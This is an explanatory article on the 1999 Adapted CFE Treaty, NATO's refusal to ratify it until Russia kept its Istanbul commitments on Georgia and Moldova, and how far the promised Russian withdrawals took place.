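# NATO's refusal to ratify the Adapted CFE Treaty until Russia met its Istanbul commitments

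## What did the states sign in Istanbul in November 1999?

The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, or CFE Treaty, capped the heavy weapons of NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact between the Atlantic Ocean and the Ural Mountains. In Istanbul on 19 November 1999, the thirty states then party to it signed an agreement to replace its limits for each alliance with limits for each country. The revised version, the Adapted CFE Treaty, never took effect. NATO's members withheld ratification (a state's formal consent to be bound by a treaty it has signed), at first until Russia met its arms limits and later until it withdrew forces from Georgia and Moldova, as it had promised at the Istanbul summit. Russia rejected the condition, suspended the original treaty in 2007 and left it in 2023. Whether NATO was entitled to insist depends a good deal on what the states agreed to in writing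 in Istanbul and which document contains each commitment.

### The treaty of 1990

Twenty-two states signed the CFE Treaty in Paris on 19 November 1990, after twenty months of talks in Vienna. They agreed to count five kinds of weapon, which diplomats call treaty-limited equipment: battle tanks, armoured combat vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters. The definitions of ground weapons depend largely on weight and calibre. A tracked battle tank, for instance, weighs at least 16.5 tonnes without fuel or ammunition and carries a gun of at least 75 millimetres, while artillery has a calibre of at least 100 millimetres.

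The main limits applied to two groups of states, the six members of the Warsaw Pact and the sixteen members of NATO. According to the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (1993), each group could keep 20,000 tanks, 30,000 armoured combat vehicles, 20,000 pieces of artillery, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters. No single state could hold more than about a third of the total for both groups. For tanks that meant 13,300, a limit that mattered mainly to the Soviet Union.

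The negotiators also set limits by region. They drew nested zones around Germany, and in the innermost one, which ran from Belgium to Poland and Hungary, each group could have at most 7,500 tanks in active units. They set stricter limits for the "flanks", the northern and southern edges of the treaty area, where each group could have at most 4,700 tanks, 5,900 armoured combat vehicles and 6,000 pieces of artillery. The southern flank included the Soviet Union's North Caucasus. *The end of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe*, Alexander Graef's account for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, explains that the zones were meant to make a large surprise attack harder to prepare.

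The members of each group divided the group's total among themselves, and a state that wanted more tanks had to find another member of its group willing to give up as many. By the time the treaty entered into force on 9 November 1992, the Warsaw Pact and the Soviet Union had both dissolved. The Soviet successor states with territory in the treaty area joined the treaty, which brought the number of parties to thirty. The White House's *Adaptation of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE)* (1999) described the two-group structure as obsolete.

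Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic joined NATO in March 1999, but the treaty still counted them in the eastern group, and they had to settle their shares of equipment with Russia. A White House fact sheet, reprinted in Disarmament Diplomacy's *CFE Treaty Amended Against Background of War in Chechnya* (1999), listed the end of that requirement as the first effect of the new structure. Russia also wanted a change, because an alliance that took in former Warsaw Pact members would command the western group's allowance plus whatever the new members brought from the eastern group. Russia and Ukraine also disliked the flank limits, which now divided their own territory, and in 1996 the parties redrew the map of the flanks without changing the numbers.

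Nobody proposed to drop the treaty, because it had worked. The parties had destroyed more than 70,000 pieces of equipment by the White House's count (Graef notes that estimates start at 50,000) and carried out thousands of inspections of each other's bases. Negotiations on a new version began in early 1997 and, according to the Arms Control Association's *CFE Adapted at OSCE Summit in Istanbul*, took nearly three years.

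### What the adapted version changed

The new text, the Agreement on Adaptation, is awkward to read because most of its articles replace passages of the 1990 treaty. The amended treaty appears as one continuous document in the Tractatenblad's *Verdrag inzake Conventionele Strijdkrachten in Europa*, an issue of the Dutch treaty series. In his *Statement on the Agreement Modifying the Conventional Armed Forces in Europe Treaty*, Clinton (1999) described the central change, which replaced limits on the armaments of two blocs with legally binding limits on each country.

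Each state received a national ceiling, which limits what it may own within the treaty area. Every state except the United States and Canada, which have no territory in that area, also received a territorial ceiling, which limits the tanks, armoured combat vehicles and artillery that may be present on its soil, whoever owns them. Aircraft and helicopters have only national ceilings. The OSCE's *Istanbul Document 1999* (2000) lists national tank ceilings of 6,350 for Russia, 3,444 for Germany, 1,812 for the United States, 220 for Georgia and 210 for Moldova. The thirty national tank ceilings add up to 35,574, compared with the 1990 limit of 40,000 for the two groups combined.

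The gap between a country's national and territorial ceilings shows how much room it has for foreign forces. Germany's territorial ceiling is 4,704 tanks, so it could host 1,260 allied tanks beside a full German force. Luxembourg may own no tanks but may host 143. In Poland, Georgia and Moldova the two ceilings are equal, so a foreign tank takes up a place that one of the country's own tanks could fill.

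The adapted treaty let any state temporarily exceed its territorial ceiling, for exercises and emergencies, by up to 153 tanks, 241 armoured combat vehicles and 140 pieces of artillery, which the parties called a basic temporary deployment. In exceptional circumstances, states in the middle of Europe could exceed their ceilings by three times as much, but states on the flanks, including Georgia and Moldova, could not. If a deployment exceeded the basic size, the Netherlands, which keeps the treaty's official papers as its depositary, had to convene all the parties within seven days to hear an explanation.

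The adapted treaty dropped the old flank zones but still limited forces on the flanks. Within its territorial ceiling, Russia accepted a lower combined ceiling of 1,300 tanks, 2,140 armoured combat vehicles and 1,680 pieces of artillery for most of the Leningrad Military District and much of the North Caucasus. Turkey and Norway had pressed for this. The limit was a delicate issue in November 1999 because Russia was fighting a war in Chechnya, in the southern area, and was over its limits there.

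The adapted treaty greatly strengthened the rule of host-state consent, under which foreign forces may stay in a country only with its agreement. The 1990 treaty had covered this in half a sentence about stationing. Article I of the adapted treaty allows treaty-limited equipment on another party's territory only in conformity with international law, the host's explicit consent or a relevant resolution of the UN Security Council. Consent "must be provided in advance, and must continue to be in effect", and the parties would notify one another whether it existed. The White House said this answered the concerns of Ukraine, Moldova, Georgia and Azerbaijan, most of which had Russian troops on their soil.

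The 1990 treaty had been closed to newcomers apart from the Soviet successors. The adapted treaty would admit any European state between the Atlantic and the Urals that took part in the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), the regional security body that hosted the summit. Each applicant would propose its own ceilings. The existing parties would then negotiate terms in the Joint Consultative Group, their standing body in Vienna, and decide by consensus. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which had left the CFE framework on becoming independent in 1991, would therefore be able to apply.

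None of this could take effect until all thirty signatories had ratified. Under Article 31, the agreement enters into force ten days after the last of them deposits its instrument of ratification with the Netherlands, and from then on the treaty exists only in its amended form. Iceland, with a ceiling of zero in every category, could therefore hold up the new limits just as Russia or the United States could. The 1990 treaty had a protocol on provisional application, which let the parties apply certain provisions before entry into force. The Agreement on Adaptation has no equivalent, and its Article 29 repeals the old protocol.

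The drafters expected a gap between signature and entry into force, and Article 30 sets out how to treat changes in a state's permitted holdings during that time. According to Hansard (1999), the record of the British Parliament, the Foreign Office minister Keith Vaz told members on 6 December that ratification by all thirty states "could take some time" and that the original treaty would remain in force meanwhile. Its limits on two groups of states, one of which no longer existed, would therefore apply until all thirty had ratified.

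### Three documents

The states adopted several texts at the Istanbul summit. Two of them contain Russia's promises on Georgia and Moldova. A third, the Agreement on Adaptation, is the only one of the three that would be binding under treaty law.

| | Agreement on Adaptation | Final Act | Istanbul Summit Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who adopted it | The thirty CFE states | The same thirty states | The leaders of the OSCE states, a wider group |
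| Legal force | Binding once all thirty ratify | Political | Political |
| Russian forces in Georgia | General rule on host-state consent only | Joint Russian-Georgian statement, as an annex | A welcome for progress in the talks |
| Russian forces in Moldova | General rule on host-state consent only | Treaty-limited equipment out or destroyed by the end of 2001 | All forces out by the end of 2002 |
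| Ratification | All thirty must ratify | An undertaking to move quickly | A hope that the CFE states will move quickly |

A political commitment is a promise between governments that treaty law does not enforce. Parliaments do not vote on it, and a government that breaks it may damage its relations with others but does not violate a treaty. Graef distinguishes a legally binding treaty from a set of politically binding commitments. The annexes to the Final Act support this distinction. Poland "commits herself politically", Slovakia "undertakes a political commitment", and the German delegate spoke under an agenda item on unilateral political commitments.

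The adapted treaty, which is binding, mentions these promises only in its preamble, where the states declare that they have taken note of the Final Act and of the statements by certain parties "concerning their political commitments". No article requires Russia to close a base in Georgia or to leave Moldova by a given date.

Many states besides Russia made promises in Istanbul. The OSCE's *Final Act of the Conference of the States Parties to the Treaty* (1999) has fourteen annexes. In the first four, the Czech Republic, Hungary, Poland and Slovakia offer to lower their ceilings or holdings over the next few years; the Czech figure for tanks, for example, would fall from 957 to 795. In seven more, states in central and eastern Europe, from Germany to Ukraine, pledge not to use the treaty's general procedure for raising territorial ceilings. In Annex 5 Russia promises restraint around Kaliningrad,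 its exclave on the Baltic coast, and in the Pskov region, saying it has "no reasons, plans or intentions" to base substantial additional combat forces there permanently. The Final Act also takes note of a Russian statement of 1 November 1999, made during the war in Chechnya, that Russia would respect all its obligations under the treaty, in particular the agreed levels of weapons.

### What Russia promised

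Russia made its promise on Georgia in a joint statement with the Georgian government on 17 November 1999, which became Annex 14 of the Final Act. It agreed to cut its treaty-limited equipment in Georgia to no more than 153 tanks, 241 armoured combat vehicles and 140 artillery systems by 31 December 2000. By the same date it would remove such equipment from its bases at Vaziani, near the capital Tbilisi, and Gudauta, in the breakaway region of Abkhazia, and from repair facilities in Tbilisi. It would disband and withdraw both bases by 1 July 2001.

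The statement gives no closing date for Russia's two other bases, at Batumi on the Black Sea and Akhalkalaki in the south. The two sides agreed to complete talks during 2000 on the "duration and modalities" of the bases' functioning, and Georgia undertook to grant Russia the right to a basic temporary deployment at both. Georgia also promised to help create the conditions for the reductions, and both sides noted that other OSCE states were ready to help pay.

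The three numbers in the statement are the size of a basic temporary deployment under the adapted treaty. Georgia's two ceilings were equal, at 220 tanks each, so 153 was the most Russian tanks it could host above its own full allowance. Russia promised to reduce its presence to fit the new rules, and Georgia promised the consent that those rules required. Graef sums up the Istanbul commitments as a complete withdrawal of Russia's remaining forces and weapons from Moldova and Georgia, but for Georgia the text provides only for a reduction, the closure of two bases and a negotiation over the other two.

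Russia's promise on Moldova did cover all its forces there. In the Final Act, the thirty states welcomed Russia's commitment to withdraw or destroy its treaty-limited equipment in Moldova by the end of 2001. They placed this "in the context of" paragraph 19 of the OSCE's *Istanbul Summit Declaration* (1999), in which the leaders welcomed Russia's wider commitment to complete the withdrawal of its forces from Moldova by the end of 2002. Annex 13 of the Final Act contains a statement by Moldova alone, not a joint statement with Russia like Georgia's. In it, Moldova gave up its right to receive temporary deployments because its constitution forbids foreign troops. Russia could therefore keep no tanks in Moldova under the temporary-deployment allowance that it was using in Georgia.

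Most of the Russian troops and an old Soviet ammunition depot were in Transnistria, a breakaway strip of eastern Moldova. The OSCE leaders offered to send an international team to assess the removal of arms and ammunition, and agreed to consider a fund to help pay for it. They did not make the withdrawal conditional on a settlement of Transnistria's status, which the declaration covers in a separate paragraph. That paragraph takes note of the "positive role" of the joint peacekeeping forces in the region, which included Russian soldiers. The leaders did not specify whether those soldiers also had to leave by 2002.

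### Ratification and review

In the Final Act, the thirty states undertook to "move forward expeditiously" with national ratification so that the new limits could enter into force as soon as possible, "taking into account" their common commitment to full and continued implementation of the existing treaty and its associated documents. Directly after this, they noted Russia's pledge on agreed levels of armaments. In the next two paragraphs, on Georgia and Moldova, they welcomed the joint statement and the Moldovan deadline without mentioning ratification. The Summit Declaration has nearly the same language on ratification, but it is weaker. In it, the OSCE leaders, some of them from states outside the treaty, expressed a hope that the CFE states would move forward.

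The Final Act does not state that a government may, or will, wait to ratify until Russia has withdrawn. It does set explicit conditions on other matters. Poland made its lower ceilings "subject to reciprocal good will and restraint" in its neighbourhood, and the Czech and Hungarian reductions would take effect only upon "successful and satisfactory conclusion of the adaptation process". Governments later argued at length over whether the Act implied a link between ratification and Russia's commitments on Georgia and Moldova.

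The Final Act provides only one occasion for checking on the promises, the treaty's second review conference in May 2001, where the states said they intended to review "the above elements, as appropriate". By then the deadline for reducing equipment in Georgia would have passed, but the deadline for closing Vaziani and Gudauta would be some weeks away, and both Moldovan deadlines would be later still. Some governments did not intend to wait that long before taking a position. According to Disarmament Diplomacy, President Clinton announced on the day he signed that he would send the agreement to the US Senate only once Russian forces were down to the flank levels.

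## How did ratification come to depend on Russian withdrawals?

On signing day, President Clinton set a condition on the number of Russian weapons in the North Caucasus. Russia had reduced that number by November 2002, but NATO's leaders now wanted it to keep its promises on Georgia and Moldova before they would ratify. The idea of using the CFE Treaty to get Russian troops out of those countries was older than either demand. Ulrich Kühn's *From Capitol Hill to Istanbul* (2009), a study for the University of Hamburg's peace research institute, traces it to the US Congress of the mid-1990s. The study looks mostly at Washington and sets aside Russia's policy towards its neighbours, so it explains why American legislators wanted the link better than why Moldova, Georgia or the European allies did.

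### The link in Congress

Late in 1993 President Yeltsin used the army against the Russian parliament, and Russia adopted a military doctrine that allowed operations in other former Soviet states if its security interests were at stake. Senators from both parties concluded that Russia was returning to old habits. Congress told the administration to report on Russian forces in Georgia, Moldova and three other countries. In October 1994 resolutions in both houses urged Russia to carry out an agreement with Moldova on withdrawing its troops, and a House bill of January 1995 would have made aid to Russia depend on that withdrawal. In the debate on the bill, Republican congressman Gerald Solomon complained in one speech about the troops in Moldova and Russia's wish to escape the CFE limits, but as separate grievances.

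William Cohen, a Republican senator, was the first to link Russia's agreement with Moldova to the CFE Treaty in legislation. In July 1995 he proposed that the president report on whether Russia was honouring the agreement, but that amendment was left out of the final act. In September he proposed a similar amendment to the foreign aid bill for 1996, adding Russian compliance with the CFE Treaty to the subjects of the report. It passed, as did another amendment calling on the United States to insist that Russia meet all its CFE obligations, including those on the flanks.

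This link was modest. The president now had to report on both troops in Moldova and compliance with the treaty, but neither depended on the other. Kühn says he cannot establish Cohen's motive. Cohen may have feared that Russian conduct in Moldova endangered the treaty, or wanted to help Moldova, or hoped to prepare the way for NATO's enlargement, since the same act named Moldova among the countries that might one day qualify for membership. Clinton made Cohen his defence secretary fifteen months later, and Kühn makes the reasonable guess that Cohen probably remembered Moldova during the talks on the adapted treaty.

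The Senate gained much more leverage in 1997 because it had to approve the Flank Document, the 1996 agreement that redrew the map of the flanks. The Clinton administration had hoped to need only simple majorities in both houses. In August 1996, Jesse Helms, the Republican chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, and his colleague William Roth objected that the document changed a treaty and so needed approval by two-thirds of the Senate. Clinton took two months to reply, and Congress had adjourned by then. The treaty's parties had to move their deadline for approval from 15 December 1996 to 15 May 1997. Clinton sent the document to the Senate only in April, about five weeks before the new deadline.

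A rejection would have endangered the talks on adapting the treaty, which were just starting, and the understanding with Russia over NATO's enlargement. Kühn argues that Clinton used the short deadline to pressure the Senate, and that Helms's committee used it against him by attaching fourteen conditions. John Kerry, a Democrat on the committee, thought some of them reflected "fear and anxiety", but he chose not to oppose them because he did not want to lose the document. Other Democrats shared the Republicans' suspicions. At a hearing on 29 April, Joe Biden asked administration officials whether they had sold out the Caucasus to get Poland into NATO, and they denied it.

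Two of the fourteen conditions bear directly on the later dispute. In Condition 1 the Senate declared that nothing in the Flank Document changed the American policy of achieving the "immediate and complete withdrawal" of Russian forces from former Soviet states that had not freely agreed to host them. In Condition 2 it told the secretary of state to open talks, "as a priority matter", to secure such withdrawals from the territory of any party to the treaty. In its report, the committee named Moldova as the intended case. Other conditions required the president to defend the rights of the newly independent states in future negotiations and report every year on Russian compliance, and the secretary of state to report on the withdrawals. Kerry said that Condition 9, which concerned the separate treaty limiting missile defences, could look like "hostage-taking".

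The Senate approved the document and the conditions on 14 May 1997 by 100 votes to 0. Clinton protested the same day that the conditions intruded on the president's constitutional control of diplomacy, but promised to carry them out.

In the conditions that Kühn quotes, the Senate told the administration to seek Russian withdrawals but did not threaten to reject a later treaty without them. Helms made that threat in a letter to Clinton of 3 February 1999. If the administration concluded the CFE talks without brokering a Russian withdrawal from Moldova and Georgia, he wrote, many senators would see a "failure to discharge the principal duty" that the Senate had assigned it. In a later letter he called the fourteen conditions "the yardstick against which the Senate measures any adapted treaty".

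Helms's letter covered Georgia as well as Moldova, and Kühn attributes the interest in Georgia to oil. American companies and officials wanted a pipeline from the Caspian to the Mediterranean that avoided Russia and Iran, and Georgia was the obvious transit country. When fighting broke out again in Abkhazia in 1998, several senators demanded that Russian peacekeepers leave. The pipeline probably explains why Georgia received so much attention that year, but it cannot explain why Georgia was included at all. A senator had called for Russia to leave both countries as early as May 1994, and Condition 2 already covered any party to the treaty with unwanted Russian troops.

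On 30 March 1999 the negotiators in the Joint Consultative Group in Vienna adopted a decision recording the "desirability of early mutually acceptable results" in Russia's separate talks with Georgia and Moldova. Kühn attributes this to American pressure, but says nobody can verify how far Helms influenced the American delegation. Georgia and Moldova also had their own reasons to insist on it, and the negotiation needed every party's agreement. By 4 November 1999 Stephen Sestanovich, the State Department's senior official for the region, was telling senators that the treaty would succeed if Russia's negotiations with the two countries did, and otherwise would not serve its purpose. The foreign ministers of Russia, Georgia and Moldova settled the withdrawal schedules in a late-night meeting on the eve of the Istanbul summit.

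### The first month

Given this history, it is surprising that Clinton did not name Georgia and Moldova when he explained what had to happen before he would send the agreement to the Senate. His statement mentioned them only among the countries that would benefit from the stronger rule on host-state consent. He said it was in America's interest to sign at once, to "lock in the commitment of other nations", but that he needed confidence in "real compliance", by which he meant Russia's pledge to reduce its forces in the North Caucasus. Nine days earlier, Republican senators had asked him not to sign at all because of the war in Chechnya.

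It was Italy's prime minister, Massimo D'Alema, who linked ratification to Georgia and Moldova that day. According to PBS NewsHour's *54 Countries Adopt New Security Charter* (1999), he said it was clear that ratification "by everyone and not just by the United States" depended on Russia honouring its commitments to withdraw from the two countries. The same report has him giving a one-year deadline for the withdrawals, although the deadlines in Russia's commitments ran to the end of 2002. He may have spoken loosely about the timing, but he stated the link plainly and presented it as something everyone already understood.

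His allies put it differently over the following weeks. In a parliamentary answer on 6 December, according to Hansard, Keith Vaz said Britain and its NATO allies had made clear that ratification would depend on how far all parties complied "with limits that have been agreed". The word "limits" describes caps on tanks and artillery much better than a promise to close a base.

NATO's defence ministers had adopted their own wording four days earlier in the *Final Communiqué* (1999), which welcomed the agreements on withdrawal from Georgia and Moldova as "important political commitments". But the ministers went on to discuss the treaty's credibility and Russia's excess weapons on the flanks, and wrote that entry into force could "only be envisaged" if every party kept within the treaty's limits. The foreign ministers adopted the same paragraphs in NATO's communiqué of 15 December. A month after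 the signing, the alliance therefore required compliance with the treaty's limits but only welcomed the withdrawals.

The ministers also wrote about entry into force and did not mention ratification by their own parliaments. Read strictly, their wording left any ally free to ratify early, because the new limits would bind nobody until all thirty states had ratified.

### From weapons to withdrawals

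When NATO's ministers met in Florence in May 2000, they added a phrase to the condition. According to NATO's *Final Communiqué* (2000), entry into force now required compliance with agreed levels of weapons, "consistent with the commitments contained in the CFE Final Act". The phrase is ambiguous because the Final Act contains both Russia's pledge on weapons levels and the passages on Georgia and Moldova. The ministers also said that they "look for" early implementation of the withdrawals, and they welcomed offers to help Russia carry them out. They were blunter about the flanks, where Russian levels had to come into line with the treaty "if entry into force is to be possible". A Russian diplomat could fairly have concluded that the flank levels were the real test. Kühn similarly reads the text as not yet making withdrawal mandatory but moving towards it.

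The wording became firmer in the communiqué of 15 December, which Disarmament Diplomacy's *NATO Ministerial Meetings* (2000) reprints. The foreign ministers now spoke of "ratification by our governments", which closed the gap that the earlier wording had left. They also put an "and" between the agreed levels and the commitments in the Final Act, so that the commitments read as a separate requirement. The ministers asked for "no less timely and effective fulfillment" of the promises on Georgia and Moldova than of those on the flanks. They noted progress in Georgia and very little in Moldova, and they called the promise to leave Moldova "unconditional".

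They introduced all this with the words "as we have made clear ever since Istanbul". That was true of D'Alema, but the alliance as a whole had made clear only that Russia must respect the limits. That same month, NATO published a second document, the *Report on Options for Confidence and Security Building Measures* (2000), which still used the milder formula. In its section on the CFE Treaty, the allies quoted the Florence text and then named the flank levels as the basis on which they would bring the treaty into force.

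According to Kühn, Russia was back within the flank limits by May 2002, which met the condition Clinton had set. But the United States had meanwhile begun to stress the Russian stockpiles in Moldova, which its ambassador to the OSCE raised in November 2001. Kühn takes this as evidence that Washington's requirements were growing, although Russia had promised in 1999 to withdraw all its forces from Moldova by the end of 2002.

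The German government's annual disarmament reports give a better view of how the allies saw one another's positions. In April 2002 the government wrote, in Kühn's translation, that "some States insist" on Russia fulfilling Istanbul obligations that it described as not relevant to the CFE Treaty. The following year's report, published after the Prague summit, presented the link between ratification and the Istanbul commitments as the position of NATO's members in general.

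The Acronym Institute's *NATO Summit, Prague, November 21-22* (2002) reprints the NATO leaders' declaration. They welcomed the "significant results" of Russia's effort to bring its flank forces down to agreed levels. They also urged Russia to fulfil the "outstanding Istanbul commitments on Georgia and Moldova", which would "create the conditions" for the allies and other parties to move ahead with ratification. This wording is softer than "can only be envisaged", and the leaders did not write that they would otherwise refuse to ratify, but they named no other obstacle. They did not list the outstanding commitments. Kühn takes them to include the ammunition and peacekeepers in Moldova and the two remaining bases in Georgia, a wide reading that Russia would contest.

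At the same summit, the leaders invited seven countries to join the alliance. Four of them (Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Slovenia) were outside the CFE Treaty and could join only the adapted version, once it was in force. The allies welcomed such countries' interest in joining the treaty, but delayed their accession by refusing to ratify it until Russia met its Istanbul commitments.

NATO kept repeating the Prague sentence. In the *Istanbul Summit Communiqué* (2004), its leaders "recall" it almost word for word and regret that Russia had missed the extended deadline of 31 December 2003 for leaving Moldova. They also asked Russia and Georgia to resume negotiations, consistent with the 1999 statement, which left the future of two Georgian bases to talks. NATO's secretary general, Jaap de Hoop Scheffer, was less careful in remarks that June (NATO, 2004). He called the Istanbul commitments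 on the Georgian bases "a precondition for the ratification" and said that Moldova needed a solution too, because of the ammunition in Transnistria.

On the day of the summit, Russia joined a statement on the subject through the NATO-Russia Council, where it and the allies met as equals. According to NATO (2004), the council members that were parties to the treaty reaffirmed their determination to fulfil the commitments in the Final Act, and the council agreed to work towards ratification by all parties. The statement set no order for the two steps, so each side could sign it without conceding anything.

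By November 2006 Russia and Georgia had agreed on the withdrawal of Russian forces. The allies welcomed this in NATO's *Riga Summit Declaration* (2006), but they regretted the lack of progress in Moldova and repeated their Prague statement that fulfilling the Istanbul commitments would create the conditions for ratification.

| NATO statement | Weapons levels | Withdrawals from Georgia and Moldova |
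|---|---|---|
| Brussels, December 1999 | Condition for entry into force | Welcome, but no condition |
| Florence, May 2000 | Condition for entry into force | Allies "look for" them; an indirect mention in the condition |
| Brussels, December 2000 | Condition for ratification | Condition for ratification, as part of the Final Act |
| Prague, November 2002 | Allies welcome Russia's reductions | The only condition left |
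| Istanbul, June 2004 | No mention | The only condition |
| Riga, November 2006 | No mention | The only condition |

### Did NATO change its condition?

Kühn thinks so. In his account the alliance "quickly began to change its position" after Istanbul, and the Prague declaration was the turning point.

*OSCE's Year-End Draft Declaration Yields to Russia on Istanbul Commitments*, a 2006 Eurasia Daily Monitor analysis, describes the Adapted CFE Treaty and the Russian withdrawals as a single package that the leaders approved together in Istanbul. It says the NATO and EU countries have held the same position "all along".

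Kühn is right about the alliance's own texts. The December 1999 communiqués contain no refusal to ratify until Russia had left Moldova, and the British government did not describe the condition in that way either. The German report of April 2002 also supports his reading. If only "some States" were insisting on the withdrawals then, the others had not yet accepted them as a condition, despite what their ministers had signed in December 2000.

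But the link predated the Prague summit. D'Alema stated it within hours of the signing, speaking for a NATO government that had no Senate conditions to satisfy. The foreign ministers included it in their December 2000 communiqué, when Russia was still well over its flank limits and nobody could accuse them of looking for a new reason to delay. Kühn goes from the Florence meeting to 2002 without discussing that communiqué, which makes the change look more sudden than it was.

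The order in which the demands appeared also has an innocent explanation. In November 1999 Russia was in breach of a binding limit, while none of its deadlines on Georgia and Moldova had arrived, and governments tend to complain first about existing breaches. The December 2000 wording came about two weeks before the first Georgian deadline, and the Prague declaration came about six weeks before the last date for leaving Moldova. This does not excuse the ministers' drafting in December 1999, when they could have reserved their position on the withdrawals with one more clause. Its absence later helped Russia argue that the conditions kept changing.

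Kühn's larger claim, that the deadlock has its roots in Congress, is harder to accept in full. The Senate's conditions and Helms's letters surely helped put the withdrawals on the agenda in Vienna, but they explain the later steps less well. Clinton, the leader whom the conditions bound, mentioned only the flanks. By Kühn's own account, Congress was busy with the aftermath of the 11 September 2001 attacks when the allies settled on the Prague formula, and it returned to Moldova and Georgia only in 2005. At most, the Senate made it risky for any American president to ratify without the withdrawals, which gave the allies who already wanted the link a powerful partner.

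### Who ratified

The Dutch Treaty Database's *Agreement on Adaptation of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* lists three ratifications, by Belarus on 4 October 2000, Kazakhstan on 14 November 2003 and Russia on 6 December 2004. Ukraine ratified but never deposited its ratification document with the Netherlands, so its entry is blank.

No NATO state ratified the adapted treaty. Nineteen of the thirty signatories were NATO members when they signed, and Bulgaria, Romania and Slovakia joined in 2004, bringing the total to twenty-two. Those three could have ratified during the more than four years before they joined, but as candidates for membership they had little reason to depart from the alliance's position. Georgia, Moldova, Armenia and Azerbaijan did not ratify either.

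Russia's ratification also came with conditions. The State Duma, the lower house of parliament, asked President Putin to attach a statement to the document. In the statement, which the Dutch record reproduces, the Duma accused NATO's members of having "invented pretexts" for delay and warned about "grey areas" outside the treaty, above all the three Baltic states, where NATO might station troops. It called on the other parliaments to ratify without delay, as the thirty states had undertaken to do in the Final Act.

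The deputies then set out the terms of their approval. Until the agreement entered into force, Russia would keep the political commitments it had made in the adaptation talks, including those on military restraint in certain regions, provided that every other party kept its own commitments under the Final Act. These expressly included the commitment to ratify quickly. The statement does not name the withdrawals from Georgia and Moldova, but its wording is broad enough to cover them. By then NATO's members were waiting for Russia to fulfil the Final Act before they ratified, and the Duma had made Russia's fulfilment conditional on their ratification.

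The Duma also listed circumstances in which Russia might take measures "affecting the regime of the CFE Treaty". These included a refusal by central European states to lower their ceilings as they had promised in 1999, and a deployment of weapons that radically changed the balance of forces with Russia. States that had joined an alliance since 1999 would have to lower their territorial ceilings, and Russia would consider each country's attitude to Russian troops on its soil when negotiating military agreements with it.

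## How much of the promised withdrawal took place?

When Russia ratified the adapted treaty in 2004, it had already kept its promises on tanks and artillery in Georgia and Moldova. It still held two bases in Georgia that it had not agreed to close and a third that it claimed to have closed. In Moldova, the trains removing its ammunition had just stopped running. Russia left the first two Georgian bases in 2007 but has never fully withdrawn from Moldova.

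### Georgia: weapons and bases

Russia did not start withdrawing from Georgia until August 2000, which left it less than five months to cut its treaty-limited equipment there to the agreed numbers, but it met the deadline. Dunay's *Either Bring the Adapted CFE Treaty into Force or Do Not* counts 35 tanks, 313 armoured combat vehicles and 27 artillery systems that Russia took out in time. Russia destroyed another 24 tanks, 90 armoured combat vehicles and two artillery systems. In 2005 the Arms Control Association reported estimates that about 3,000 troops, 80 tanks, 200 armoured combat vehicles and 140 artillery pieces remained. The equipment was still within the limits agreed in 1999.

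Russia also returned the Vaziani air base by the 1 July 2001 deadline. Earlier that year, however, it had introduced visas for Georgians, many of whom worked in Russia, and interrupted gas deliveries. Dunay thinks Russia was most probably trying to get Georgia's approval for the remaining Russian troops to stay.

Russia and Georgia had promised to finish their talks on the other two bases, Batumi and Akhalkalaki, during 2000, but finished five years late. According to RIA Novosti's *Russia completed troop withdrawal from Georgia a year early* (2007), Russia first asked for 14 years to withdraw and later for eight, while Georgia first offered three to four years and then two or three. Russia also demanded hundreds of millions of dollars to cover the cost of moving, according to Kakachia's *An End to Russian Military Bases in Georgia?* (2008).

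The foreign ministers agreed on an outline on 30 May 2005, and officials signed the details in Sochi on 31 March 2006. Russia had to remove the heavy equipment from its bases at Batumi and Akhalkalaki by the end of 2006, then close Akhalkalaki and take out all other weapons by the end of 2007 (Peuch 2006, *Georgia*, Radio Free Europe). A Russian general said that Batumi would close during 2008. Some of the equipment was to go to Russia's base at Gyumri in Armenia, which alarmed Azerbaijan.

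Russia closed its regional headquarters in Tbilisi in December 2006, according to the Jamestown Foundation, an American research group critical of Moscow. Civil Georgia's *Russia Transfers Akhalkalaki Military Base to Georgia* dates the handover of Akhalkalaki to 27 June 2007. Russia handed over Batumi on 13 November, and the last train left two days later, almost a year ahead of schedule.

### The dispute over Gudauta

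Gudauta is in Abkhazia, which the Georgian government did not control. In their joint statement, the Russian Federation and Georgia (1999) set 1 July 2001 as the date for closing the base. They also agreed to settle by then who would use the remaining buildings, and mentioned joint use as a possibility. Georgia did not accept how Russia then used them.

Russia declared the Gudauta base disbanded on the day of the deadline, but its troops were still there. Its Defence Ministry said there had been no time to build housing for them in Russia, and it turned down a British request to inspect the site. In November the Foreign Ministry announced that the last personnel had left "several days ago". Interfax's *Russian military wraps up withdrawal from Gudauta* carried the ministry's statement that the base was now disbanded "not only de jure but de facto too". The ministry added that some installations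 would serve the peacekeepers of the Commonwealth of Independent States, an association of former Soviet republics, and these peacekeepers were Russian soldiers. Georgia replied that several hundred Russian soldiers were still at the base, and Russia said that those were the peacekeepers.

No outside body ever established how much of the promised withdrawal took place. On 15 June 2002 four military experts from the OSCE spent two hours at Gudauta, after telling their hosts that they had come to prepare for later inspections, not to carry one out. Russian officers told them that the heavy arms had gone and that only a logistics and support unit for the peacekeepers remained. According to Civil Georgia's *Moscow Comments on Gudauta Base in Abkhazia*, the Russian Foreign Ministry said in May 2006 that the experts had "ascertained" the withdrawal and had only lacked the mandate to confirm it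 formally.

A legal dispute held up later inspections. Russia argued that it had notified the treaty's parties of Gudauta's closure in July 2001, so the site was closed to ordinary inspections. Interfax's *Russia not against inspection of Gudauta military base in Abkhazia* explains that Russia would accept an inspection under another section of the inspection protocol. But Russia also wanted Georgia to guarantee the inspectors' safety, and Kakachia points out that both governments knew Georgia could guarantee nothing in Abkhazia. In the 2005 agreement on the other bases, the two countries agreed to let an international mission monitor the site, and the OSCE expected the mission's report to show whether Russia had kept its promise. A year later, Russia offered to admit observers in a group initiated by Germany. In August 2008, Kakachia still described inspections as impossible because of Russia's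 stance.

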